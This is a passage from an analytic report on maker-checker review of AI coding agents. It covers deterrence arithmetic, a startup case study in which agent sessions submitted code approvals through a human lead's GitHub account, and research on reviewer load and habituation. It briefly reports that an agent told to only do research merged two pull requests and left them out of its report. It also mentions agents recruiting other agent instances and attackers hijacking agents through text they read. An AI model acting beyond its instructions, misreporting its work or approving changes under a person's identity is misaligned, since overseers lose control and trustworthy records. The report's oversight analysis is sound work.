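Suppose the false invoice is for $12,000, and losing the job and facing prosecution would be as bad for the clerk as losing $200,000. Even a fairly careless checker who catches just one false invoice in ten would deter the clerk, because the clerk would expect to gain $10,800 and lose $20,000.

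An agent faces almost no penalty for being caught. A company can shut it down or switch to another model, but that prospect probably doesn't restrain an agent the way prison restrains a clerk, and it won't restrain an outside attacker who has taken control of the agent. A checker who catches one in ten of a compromised agent's bad changes therefore lets the other nine through. The checker has to catch far more of them to give the same protection as against a clerk who fears prison.

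The need for an accomplice also deters people more than agents. A clerk who asks a colleague to approve a false invoice risks being reported. If half of all colleagues would report the clerk, asking has an expected cost of $100,000, for a $12,000 share. An agent takes no comparable risk when it asks another agent for help, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did when it messaged a second Claude instance.

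But the rule is still useful when nobody can punish the maker. The checker can catch a bad change, whether it came from malice or a mistake, and the agent can't merge the change by itself. Neither benefit depends on the agent fearing punishment, though both depend heavily on how well the checker reviews the change. A payments department, by contrast, can get some protection from a checker who is merely known to look occasionally.

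### Punishing the person who assigned the task

One reply is that a company can dismiss Ana, and a prosecutor can charge her, even if nobody can do the same to Copilot. This is a good reply if Ana deliberately does wrong. The session logs might make her easier to catch than a programmer working alone, because she would have to ask for the hidden login in writing. Under the requester rule, she would also need to recruit Ben or get the code past him.

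Turning on Copilot's approvals removes much of this deterrent. Ana would no longer need an accomplice, only a change that the reviewer fails to object to. She could also keep trying, since a developer can click a button to request another review. If the reviewer catches her hidden flaw 61% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is:

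*1 − 0.61³ = 0.77, or 77%*

The 61% comes from ordinary bugs, and real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, so this is only a rough guide. It does show that repeated reviews can help the team if any one of them can block the merge, but can help Ana if a single approval is enough. Ben would probably become suspicious by the third attempt.

The reply is much weaker when Ana did nothing wrong. If the agent made its own false assumption about postcodes, the threat of dismissal might make her write clearer tasks and read the results, but it can't deter an error she didn't know about. If an attacker hijacked the agent through text it read, the records would still show Ana as the co-author. A dishonest developer could also falsely claim that the agent was hijacked. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to know what Ana asked for, what the agent did on its own and who decided to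 accept the result. GitHub's logs for its own agent may show the first two. When agents share a developer's account, even the approval may not show whether a person made the decision.

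## A startup where an agent session submitted the approvals

In September 2026, Bashi AI, a London startup, realised it couldn't tell which of its approvals came from people, because its coding agents worked through employees' GitHub accounts and were submitting some approvals themselves. The company's software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential financial documents, so prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to show the auditor that someone other than the author had approved every change.

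Manji, the company's technical lead, studied all 786 pull requests that the team merged between July 21 and October 16, comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions. A session is one run of an agent, from its instructions to its final report. Researchers who use only public data can't make this comparison, because they can see what each account did but not who was using it.

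### Three people and many sessions

The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers, whom the study calls E1 and E2. All their agent sessions ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Manji ran many sessions at once and gave them different jobs. Some wrote code, one tracked the work and carried out merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals.

No agent had its own GitHub account. Each session used the login of the person running it, whether Manji or an engineer. Similarly, if a payments manager gave an assistant their password, the bank's log would show the manager approving every payment, even when the assistant had made the decision.

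The transcripts fill part of this gap. Manji searched them for commands to approve or merge, and matched each command to an event on GitHub. From September 28 to October 16, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting those opened by a bot that updates outside software packages. An agent session had submitted each of these approvals. A hand check of 15 approval matches found no mistakes.

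### The test for each merge

Manji didn't assume that branch protection had worked, and recalculated the result for every merge from GitHub's records. A merge passed if both of these things happened before it:

- An account other than the author's approved the exact version that the team merged, and that approval still stood.
- The required check, a run of automated tests, started and finished successfully on that same version.

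Suppose Ben approves the Irish postcode form at 2:00, the agent pushes a revision at 2:05, and someone merges it at 2:10. This merge fails the test because Ben approved different code. It would also fail if the code's own tests didn't pass until 2:15, because that result would come too late to block the merge.

Leaving out the update bot's pull requests, the results were:

| Period | Merges | Passed | Share |
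|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, July 21 to September 27 | 391 | 103 | 26% |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 69% |
| Enforced, October 3 to 16, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 100% |

Missing or outdated approvals caused most of the failures in the setup period. The required check had passed in time for 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 had no approval from a second account before the merge, and 22 had approval only for an older version. The team was still building its process, and administrators could merge without approval.

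Of the 18 failures in the transition period, 14 were approved after the merge and four were never approved. Nearly all of them happened during an emergency security fix. The credentials that let an agent session approve a change also let it suspend the rule requiring approval.

Four of the 18 also lacked a passing check, although the team's log recorded them as passing. A merge script had read a summary of the test results instead of the required check. The tests had failed for three of the merges and hadn't started for the fourth. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the changes may have been fine. The script now reads the required check.

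From October 3, every merge into the main branch passed. An auditor who looked only at GitHub's records would have seen a perfect score.

### What the 71 merges show

Manji then looked at whose approval each of the 263 merges rested on:

| Account that opened the pull request | Account that approved it | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| The lead's, used by agents | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
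| An engineer's | The lead's, used by an agent session | 71 |

In 57 of the 71 cases, the engineer's pull request also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it. In those cases, an agent had built the change and another agent session had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work.

A person may have made the decision on all 71 changes, or on none of them. Of the 86 approvals that sessions submitted through the lead's account, some carried Manji's own decisions. Manji left others to the sessions, with instructions to review the code critically, and kept no record of which were which. If the engineers' own approvals all reflected their decisions, a second person decided between 73% and 100% of the merges into the main branch, and nobody can now narrow that range. Even the 73% is uncertain, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers'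 computers.

If an agent session did decide some of the 71 approvals, they would still be better than Stephan's unread affidavits, since a model had reviewed the code first and most of the approvals went through a script that required the tests to pass. But the engineer who directed the work would be the only person involved. The approving session also ran the same product as the agents that wrote much of the code, so it could easily make the same mistakes, just as the three approvers at Citibank all held the same mistaken belief.

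Manji would have needed just under 12 hours over two weeks to review all 71 changes personally using GitHub's ten-minute plan. That seems reasonable for a company that handles confidential financial documents, though ten minutes may be too short for many of the changes.

Manji measured approvals and tests but not how many faults reached customers, so the study doesn't show whether the 71 changes were worse than the other 192.

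### Who executes and who decides

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan) ran into a similar limit with public records. It found 54 pull requests that an automated account had merged. In 33 of these, a person had completed a review first, so the bot probably carried out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. For those, the logs look the same whether the team had told GitHub to merge automatically once the tests passed or software made the decision.

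The 54 merges were only 0.24% of the merges in the study. This suggests that people nearly always decide, although Chung and Hassan would have counted an agent using a person's account as a person. They counted an account as an agent only if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude".

From September 28, the lead's account made 317 of the 332 merges at Bashi that didn't come from the update bot. That method would count all 317 as human, although agent sessions issued the command for at least 262 of them. The 0.24% therefore measures how often bots merge under their own names, and the share of merges that agents carry out could be much higher. The gap between the two may be smaller in Chung and Hassan's data, which comes mostly from mid-2025, when developers had probably handed fewer merges to agents.

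The same problem affects records of who wrote the code, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote a computer-checkable proof. Models produced all 2,778 commits, but 2,314 (83%) appear under human accounts because, early in the project, agents running on developers' computers used the developers' saved Git credentials.

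Better labels still wouldn't show whether a person had checked the agent's work. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the documentation for four coding agents and GitHub's merge controls, along with seven providers' terms of service. The terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking the agent's output, but they found no documented feature that records whether the customer did so. Even a control that requires a person to act may require only a click, and Chung and Hassan couldn't tell a 30-second approval from a thorough review in their data.

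### Approvals of an earlier version

Bashi did much better at tying approvals to the exact code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that if an old approval still counts after the code changes, an attacker can add dangerous code just before the merge.

On Bashi's protected branches, GitHub cancelled an approval whenever new code was pushed. Between September 28 and October 16, it cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, a quarter of the total. The team approved 83 of the 84 again before merging. The other was a release that went out during the emergency fix and was approved five hours later.

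Cancelling approvals also creates work that needs little thought. In 29 of the 106 cases, the new code only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. E1 said re-approving after an update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort". This is reasonable when the diff is the same, but a reviewer who approves many unchanged diffs may stop checking whether they are unchanged.

The rule covered only the main branch and the production branch, from which the company releases its software. Agents often built a large change as a stack, a chain of pull requests where each one builds on the one below. On October 14, an engineer approved all eight pull requests in a stack within ten minutes, with a written review for each. An agent then combined them in 58 seconds by merging the upper seven downwards.

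Each of these merges changed the code in the pull request below. Six of the seven merges therefore relied on an approval of an earlier version and happened before the tests had started on the new one. The tests later passed. GitHub's history shows that Manji made all seven merges.

This didn't break Bashi's rule, because none of the seven went into a protected branch. When the combined change was ready for the main branch, GitHub had cancelled the engineer's earlier approval, so the engineer had to approve the whole change, which had 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. The new approval came about 34 minutes after the agent finished combining the parts. Even if the engineer spent all that time reading, the pace would have been about 39 lines a minute. Having already approved the parts would help, but two changes that work separately can still fail together. GitHub's record can't show whether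 the engineer checked for that.

### Approvals with a condition

On October 16, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". E1 wanted the code fixed first because it could produce a wrong figure that would pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals. The lead's account merged both pull requests without the fix, and E1 later opened a separate pull request to make one of the corrections.

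E1 found a problem and described it, as a checker should. But GitHub acts only on whether the reviewer chose "approve" or "request changes", not on conditions in the comment. A human colleague merging the pull request might have read the comment and waited. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge until the reviewer is satisfied.

### What the two engineers read

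Manji asked the engineers whether they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, and each answered privately. E1 chose 3 out of 5 and E2 chose 4. E1 usually reads much of the diff but not all of it.

The engineers' accounts approved a median of 6.5 pull requests per day of reviewing, far fewer than the 400 documents Stephan signed a day. But the pull requests were large. One fairly typical example changed 922 lines, and 6.5 of that size would total about 6,000 lines a day.

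E1 also uses review agents, which read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks whether their findings are right, edits the text and decides whether to block the change. The approval therefore reflects E1's own judgment, but E1 mostly examines what the agents noticed. If the writing agent and the review agents share the false assumption about Irish postcodes, E1 will have no finding about D6W to check.

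Neither engineer could reliably tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request. E1 rated this 2 out of 5 and E2 rated it 3. E1 said knowing wouldn't change the review: "I answer agent work with agent review".

E2 found it useful to test a change against something outside the diff, such as values at the edge of the permitted range. Reading the diff alone, "like a model would", added little. E1 similarly found it useful to test claims against real data, and much less useful to confirm what the automated tests had already shown.

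In one case, a new test passed in the automated run but failed three of the five times E1 ran it. A test that fails 60% of the time has a 40% chance of passing a single run, but only about a 1% chance of passing five in a row. A more careful reading of the diff might not have revealed the problem, which the team fixed before merging.

These accounts only weakly support the condition that a checker needs independent evidence, because they come from two people describing their own work to their manager, who told them he might quote them.

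### One firm, described by its technical lead

The study covers one company, three people and two weeks with the rule fully in force. Manji directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. This could bias the account, although it includes many details that reflect badly on Manji's own process. Bashi can't release the transcripts or the product code, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Manji suggests that one of the engineers could rerun the merge test as a stronger check.

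The findings about accounts are more convincing than those about review quality. One working example is enough to show that an approval record can be perfect without identifying who made the decision. The study can't establish how often this happens at other companies.

No auditor has assessed the evidence either. By October 16, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where an auditor would probably test them. Manji expects the auditor to take the approvals on those changes as the technical lead's own.

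### Remedies, mostly untested

Manji proposes several changes, but Bashi had put few of them into practice during the study:

| Remedy | What it should achieve | Tested at Bashi? |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents their own accounts | Show when an agent acted | No |
| Count only approvals from named people | Stop an agent's approval from meeting the rule | No |
| Keep a decision record that agents can't write | Show which person accepted the change | No |
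| Require someone other than the last person to push code to approve it | Stop an account from approving its own late changes | No |
| Make merge scripts read the required check itself | Stop a summary from hiding a failed test | Yes |
| Repeat the merge test on a schedule | Find merges that branch protection missed | Once, for the study |

The first three remedies work much better together. Separate accounts alone don't stop agents from approving changes, and naming the approvers doesn't help if agents use those people's logins. With both in place, an approval from a login that no agent can use also serves as the decision record.

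A note from an agent saying "Manji approved this" would be much weaker, and no more independent than the Revlon maker's email.

Written instructions to agents are also a poor substitute. In August, Manji told a session to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The session's report left out the merges, so Manji discovered them through a routine query. Of the 45 standing corrections Manji later wrote for agents, only three had a technical control behind them, seven had a partial one, and 35 had none.

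Platforms have begun to add better records, though most of them wouldn't have solved Bashi's problem:

- GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) describes a new record of which account pushed each commit. This makes it harder to forge an author's name, but Bashi's agents were using Manji's real account.
- GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields that identify an agent's actions, its session and the person who started it. Enterprise owners can filter the log for Copilot's activity over the last 180 days, which is less than half of a full year's audit. An agent using a person's login would presumably look like the person.
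- Since October, agents built with Copilot's development kit have been able to send requests to Copilot under an organisation's identity instead of a person's, according to GitHub (2026). That helps separate their usage, but doesn't decide whose account submits an approval.
- Gerrit, another code review platform, can now mark votes and comments as AI-generated, as Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports. It also denies the permission for AI review by default. The label may not help if an agent votes through a person's account and leaves it off.

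More elaborate security records have a similar limit. Farrag and Saber point out that tools such as in-toto and Sigstore can prove that a named identity performed a step, but not that a person reviewed the change. A team that adopted all of Manji's remedies would know who accepted each change, but would still need to ask reviewers what they had looked at.

Three days after the study period ended, agents at Bashi were still using the lead's account. Manji plans to give the agents their own identities before the auditor tests the company's controls, and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals.

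## Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company that set out to double its output with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Bashi, with only three engineers, was too small to show how a large group of reviewers copes when agents start writing much more code.

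In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools with no spending limit. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

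The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The target may also have affected reviewers, because a rejected pull request doesn't add to the count of merged ones, but the study doesn't test this.

### Comparing developers with themselves

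Early adopters of AI at this company were already far more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would exaggerate the tools' effect. The researchers instead measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

Suppose a developer who opens 20 pull requests a month starts using AI in October and then opens 30 a month. Over the same period, the comparison colleagues go from 20 to 22. Something other than AI presumably caused that 10% rise, such as a deadline that affected everyone. The estimated effect of AI is the developer's growth divided by the colleagues' growth, which is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36, or a 36% increase.

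This works only if the developer would otherwise have followed the same trend as those colleagues. The data from before adoption support that assumption, but they can't rule out that some people started using AI and working harder in the same month.

By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.46 times its old level as the developer used it more. Stricter versions of the comparison gave smaller and less certain estimates. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for users and non-users at the same time, so the researchers can't say how much of it came from AI.

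The method can't isolate the effect on code review because the whole company got automated reviewers at about the same time, leaving no group without them for comparison. The review figures are before-and-after totals, which other changes at the company could have influenced.

### What happened to review

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking the share that people reviewed soon after the target was set. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

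Percentages hide how differently each kind of review grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end:

| | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% | 50 | About 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

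Reviews with comments grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Nearly all the other growth was in approvals without comments and pull requests that no person reviewed, which increased ninefold.

Because so many pull requests skipped human review, the number each reviewer looked at probably rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level rather than doubling. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

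A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may still have read it carefully. The AI reviewer may have already raised the obvious points, as bots wrote about half of all the comments. But if human reviewers had kept reading as closely, and the code had been no better, they should have found more to comment on as the amount of code grew. Company-wide totals also can't show whether individual reviewers became more lenient as they gained experience with agents' work.

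Pull requests that got a proper review moved slowly. The time within which 90% of all merged pull requests were finished peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those where a person wrote a comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth began. The overall time improved because more changes skipped this slower review, not because people reviewed faster.

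After the target was set, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments, after allowing for size. He and colleagues suspect that pull requests were queuing for reviewers' attention. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, offer another possible explanation in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* When a pull request arrives without a reason for the change, evidence of testing or a person who will look after the code, the reviewer has to do that work.

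### A model of a reviewer's day

The study doesn't record how long anyone spent reading, but a simple model can show why doubling a reviewer's load might more than double the number of missed defects. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers don't come from the company.

Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day, divides them equally among the day's pull requests, and faces a defect in one pull request out of ten. The chance of finding a defect in *t* minutes is:

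*chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−t/10)*

Here *e* is about 2.718. Under the formula, every ten minutes of reading gives the reviewer a 63% chance of finding a defect that hasn't yet been found. A defect is therefore much more likely to be found in the first ten minutes than in the third ten.

| Pull requests a day | Minutes for each | Defects arriving | Chance of missing each | Defects that escape |
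|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| 10 | 24 | 1 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 12 | 2 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 55% | 2.20 |

Going from 10 pull requests a day to 20 increases the number of defects that escape review more than sixfold, because twice as many defects arrive and the reviewer is 3.3 times as likely to miss each one.

The increase depends heavily on how much time the reviewer already had. Four hours a day is a generous assumption. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites research that found Microsoft developers spent an average of four hours a *week* on code review, or 48 minutes a day over a five-day week. With that much time, a reviewer would already miss 62% of defects at 10 pull requests a day. Doubling the load would then multiply the number of missed defects by only about 2.5, because the reviewer was already doing less careful reading.

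The model also gives every reviewer the same load. In the projects studied in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023), the busiest 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. If ten of the model's reviewers share 100 pull requests a day equally, 0.9 defects escape each day, compared with 4.4 if two of them do 80% of the reviews. Spreading the load more evenly could therefore help as much as hiring, if the less busy reviewers know the code well enough to judge it.

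### How reading speed affects the defects found

Researchers have measured how reading speed affects reviews for decades, mostly in formal inspections or training courses where people recorded their time and every defect. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used data from a course in which programmers reviewed their own programs. Programmers who reviewed more slowly found a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers adjusted for each programmer's ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found more than half of the defects.

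But the difference between fast and slow reviews was fairly small. Paulk's earlier study of data from the same course, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), reported that reviews faster than 200 lines an hour removed 42–44% of defects, compared with 52–55% for slower ones. Whether a review was fast or slow explained only 2–3% of the variation in results.

Older inspection studies found a much stronger effect. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) quotes measurements that Russell published in 1991. The last column below multiplies the first two:

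| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The inspectors found about six errors an hour however fast they read. If code reviewers followed the same pattern, the number of defects they found would depend on the hours they spent reviewing and hardly at all on the volume of code. For a team whose reviewers find half of the defects, doubling the code without adding review hours would triple the number that escape, because the reviewers would find no more defects than before.

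Finding more errors may partly explain why some inspections were slower, since inspectors stop to discuss and record each error. Inspectors who happened to get code with few errors would finish faster and look careless even if they weren't.

Security defects show a similar pattern. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, and developers with more reviews were more likely to miss it. Those who do the most reviews may also get the hardest changes, so the second result isn't clear proof that fatigue causes missed defects.

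One of Paulk's data sets doesn't fit this pattern. In 162 inspections by an experienced team maintaining a high-reliability system, the fast inspections removed 72% of defects and the slower ones 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paulk suggests that the project had so many quality controls that a weakness in one hardly mattered.

### Correcting the curve

The model is probably most wrong about slow reviews, where it predicts that a reviewer will find nearly every defect. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) analysed detailed records from industrial projects. At an avionics organisation, developers reviewing their own code at 709 lines an hour found 14% of the defects present, while colleagues inspecting it at 214 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't explain the whole gap, because the colleagues also hadn't written the code. At a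 second organisation, colleagues read only 64 lines an hour and still found only 65% of the defects.

The figures come from different companies with different code, but they suggest that some defects can't be found by reading the code, however long the reviewer spends. For example, the reviewer of the Irish postcode form could read the whole diff carefully without learning that D6W exists.

Suppose, then, that no amount of reading finds more than 70% of defects:

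*chance of finding it = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−t/10))*

Now 0.36 defects escape per day at 10 pull requests a day, and 1.02 at 20. Doubling the load multiplies escaped defects by 2.8 instead of 6.6. That is less alarming, but the review of each pull request still gets worse, because the share that carry a defect past the reviewer rises from 3.6% to 5.1%.

The larger pull requests at He and colleagues' company would make reviews even more hurried. Someone who spends 24 minutes on a 35-line change reads about 88 lines an hour, while someone who spends 12 minutes on a 61-line change reads 305. Experts disagree about how fast is too fast. A study by a seller of review software, published on CMCrossroads, puts the limit at 500 lines an hour, more than twice the speed that Kemerer and Paulk examined.

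### Why the share of reverts stayed flat

If defects were getting past review more often, a larger share of pull requests should have been reverts, which undo earlier pull requests. He and colleagues found that this share fell slightly overall, and that the share among a developer's own pull requests did not rise after they started using AI.

Even if the share of pull requests reverted had stayed exactly the same, the company would have had 3.1 times as many reverts, because pull requests grew 3.1 times. But the model predicts a rising share, even with the corrected curve, so either the model is wrong about this company or something hid or offset the extra defects.

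Reverts may be a poor measure of defects. A team reverts a change when something breaks soon after the merge and undoing it is the quickest fix. If the new address form rejected D6W, the team would probably correct the rule and keep the rest of the form. Agents may make reverts even rarer, because they can write a correction in minutes. If only one escaped defect in 20 led to a revert, the model's predicted rise from 3.6% to 5.1% would add less than one revert per 1,000 pull requests, which could easily go unnoticed among the month-to-month changes.

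Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times as AI use rose, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. That could mean there were more new bugs, or that developers had time to fix old ones. The researchers had no bug reports to show which explanation was right.

The researchers checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written work. Bug fixes rose by 5.3 percentage points, but new features also rose by 4.8 points, so the developers seem to have been busier overall. This is weak evidence that the AI-written work was good, because a fix by the same developer followed 45.5% of pull requests within a week anyway, and the researchers couldn't tell which fixes repaired which changes.

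Automated review is a more hopeful explanation. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a known bug. Counting only its five most serious comments on each pull request, the best reviewer caught 47.7% of the bugs with a model from February 2026 and 71.9% with one from July. The July version found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the merge, so it catches many defects that human reviewers miss. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, which suggests that some bugs are harder for both people and AI to find.

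The February result is more relevant because the company's data end in April. AI reviewers did considerably worse on a large company's private code. Suppose the company's AI reviewer caught 40% of the defects that people missed. It reviewed 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% afterwards, so in the corrected model the share of pull requests with an escaped defect would stay at 3.4% even though the load doubled. Allowing for the pull requests that no person reviewed, the share would rise only slightly, from 3.9% to 4.0%.

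AI review could therefore plausibly have offset all the damage from thinner human review, but this depends on a guess about how well the AI worked. If it caught only 20% of what people missed, the share would rise from 3.5% to 4.3% of pull requests.

The code may also have improved. In the corrected model, a fall in the defect rate from 10% to about 7% would cancel out the doubled load. That fall is plausible because the company got several new generations of models during the period, but nobody measured the defect rate. AI-written pull requests drew more comments than others but needed no more rounds of revision, which doesn't clearly show that either kind of code was better.

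Another possibility is that human review had never caught many serious bugs, so the company lost little when there was less of it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites research at Microsoft that concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind and help mainly by spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. The inspections that Nichols studied were more formal than an ordinary pull request review, so the 70% limit may be much too high. With a limit of 20%, doubling the load would raise the share of pull requests with an escaped defect only from 8.2% to 8.6%, even without help from AI. In that case, the main loss would be that staff understood their own code less well, which wouldn't show up in reverts.

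Finally, reviewers may have been sensible about what they skipped. The model divides time equally among pull requests, but a reviewer with 20 of them can approve the trivial ones in a minute each and spend the afternoon on the login system. The number of reviews with comments grew slightly faster than the number of reviewers, roughly as it would if people protected their most careful work. Some companies now decide in advance which changes need human review. He and colleagues recommend doing this and monitoring which code people no longer review. They can't say whether the reviewers in their study picked the right changes to skip.

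### Honeycomb's incidents

Incidents are closer than reverts to what customers care about. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, also set out to double its engineers' productivity, and Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports what happened to its incident count:

| | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | About 18.5 | 1 |
| January to March 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
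| April to June 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

Pull requests were at about 2.5 times their old level in the first of those 2026 quarters and stayed roughly flat in the second, after allowing for weeks when the company froze merges. Over the half-year, incidents averaged 2.3 times the 2024 level. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grew about in line with the volume of changes. It reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, but says the extra incidents put real strain on its teams.

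This is broadly consistent with the flat revert share. At both companies, failures per change stayed roughly the same while the number of changes grew, so there were many more failures. The two results probably look contradictory because the revert figure is a share and the near tripling of incidents is a count.

Honeycomb's figures are also evidence against the original model. With the same number of reviewers, going from 10 to 25 pull requests a day would multiply escapes by 10.6, or by 3.9 with the 70% limit. The actual increase was smaller than either, but Honeycomb hired engineers during the period, so the load on each reviewer grew less than the number of pull requests. Honeycomb did not let software approve pull requests at the time, so AI approvals can't explain the difference.

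The incident count also has weaknesses. It comes from a company describing its own success, and it depends on what staff choose to call an incident. Some incidents have causes that no reviewer could see in a diff, such as a sudden rush of customers. The company also moved people onto new products during the same months, and its main codebase doubled in less than a year and a half.

Under the maker-checker rule, uncaught faults should grow faster than volume when reviewers have less time for each change. Neither company's figures clearly show that, but it may be too early to tell. After the first quarter of 2026, Honeycomb's incidents seemed to lag well behind its output. Three months later they had caught up, although pull requests had not grown further. Faults can take weeks or months to surface, and He and colleagues' data stop in April 2026, just after their company's steepest rise in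 output.

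## How 400 reviewers' approvals changed with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers in public GitHub projects from January to July 2025, whereas He and colleagues had only company-wide totals. The reviewers approved agents' pull requests more readily as they gained experience. The researchers favor habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving and looked less closely. The evidence is fairly solid for the rise in approvals but much weaker for habituation.

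### Comparing reviewers with themselves

The data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects. Yu and colleagues used projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and kept the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in date order and compared the earlier half with the later half. They also split each person's reviews into tenths, then pooled everyone's first tenth, second tenth and so on.

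This is better than comparing January with July, because lenient newcomers could raise the approval rate even if nobody changed their habits.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median wait between a pull request's opening and its review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

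The change looks smaller between the first and second halves of reviewers' experience, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a tenth of their experience is less than two reviews, and the figures for tenths mostly describe busier reviewers.

When the approval rate was 27.9%, most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict rather than rejections. One pull request can receive several reviews. If Ben comments twice on the postcode form and then approves it, that counts as three reviews and one approval. Reviewers gave one approval for every 3.6 reviews in the first tenth and one for every 2.4 in the last. The rate would therefore rise if agents' work needed fewer rounds of correction, even if every reviewer stayed as strict as before.

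### Agents' changes and people's changes

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient about everything, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews of agents' work and 37.8% of reviews of people's work. By June, the share for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the share for agents' work. The gap was wider in July, but there were only 207 reviews of people's work that month.

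This is good evidence against general leniency, but it compares monthly totals because only 26 reviewers had enough data to be followed individually. The approval rate for people's work may have fallen because developers were giving agents their easier tasks and keeping the harder ones, which would also raise the rate for agents' work without any change in the reviewers. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, which is slight evidence against this explanation, though size doesn't always reflect difficulty.

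The results for individual agents are less clear than the overall result:

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate, earlier to later half | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 points | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 points | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 points | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 points | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's range excludes zero. The other agents may have had the same rise as Copilot or none at all, so the pattern may not hold for every coding agent.

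### Three explanations

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that they could trust agents (earned trust), they may have had too much to review (backlog pressure), or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals (habituation). Habituation would fit both the prevalence effect and automation bias.

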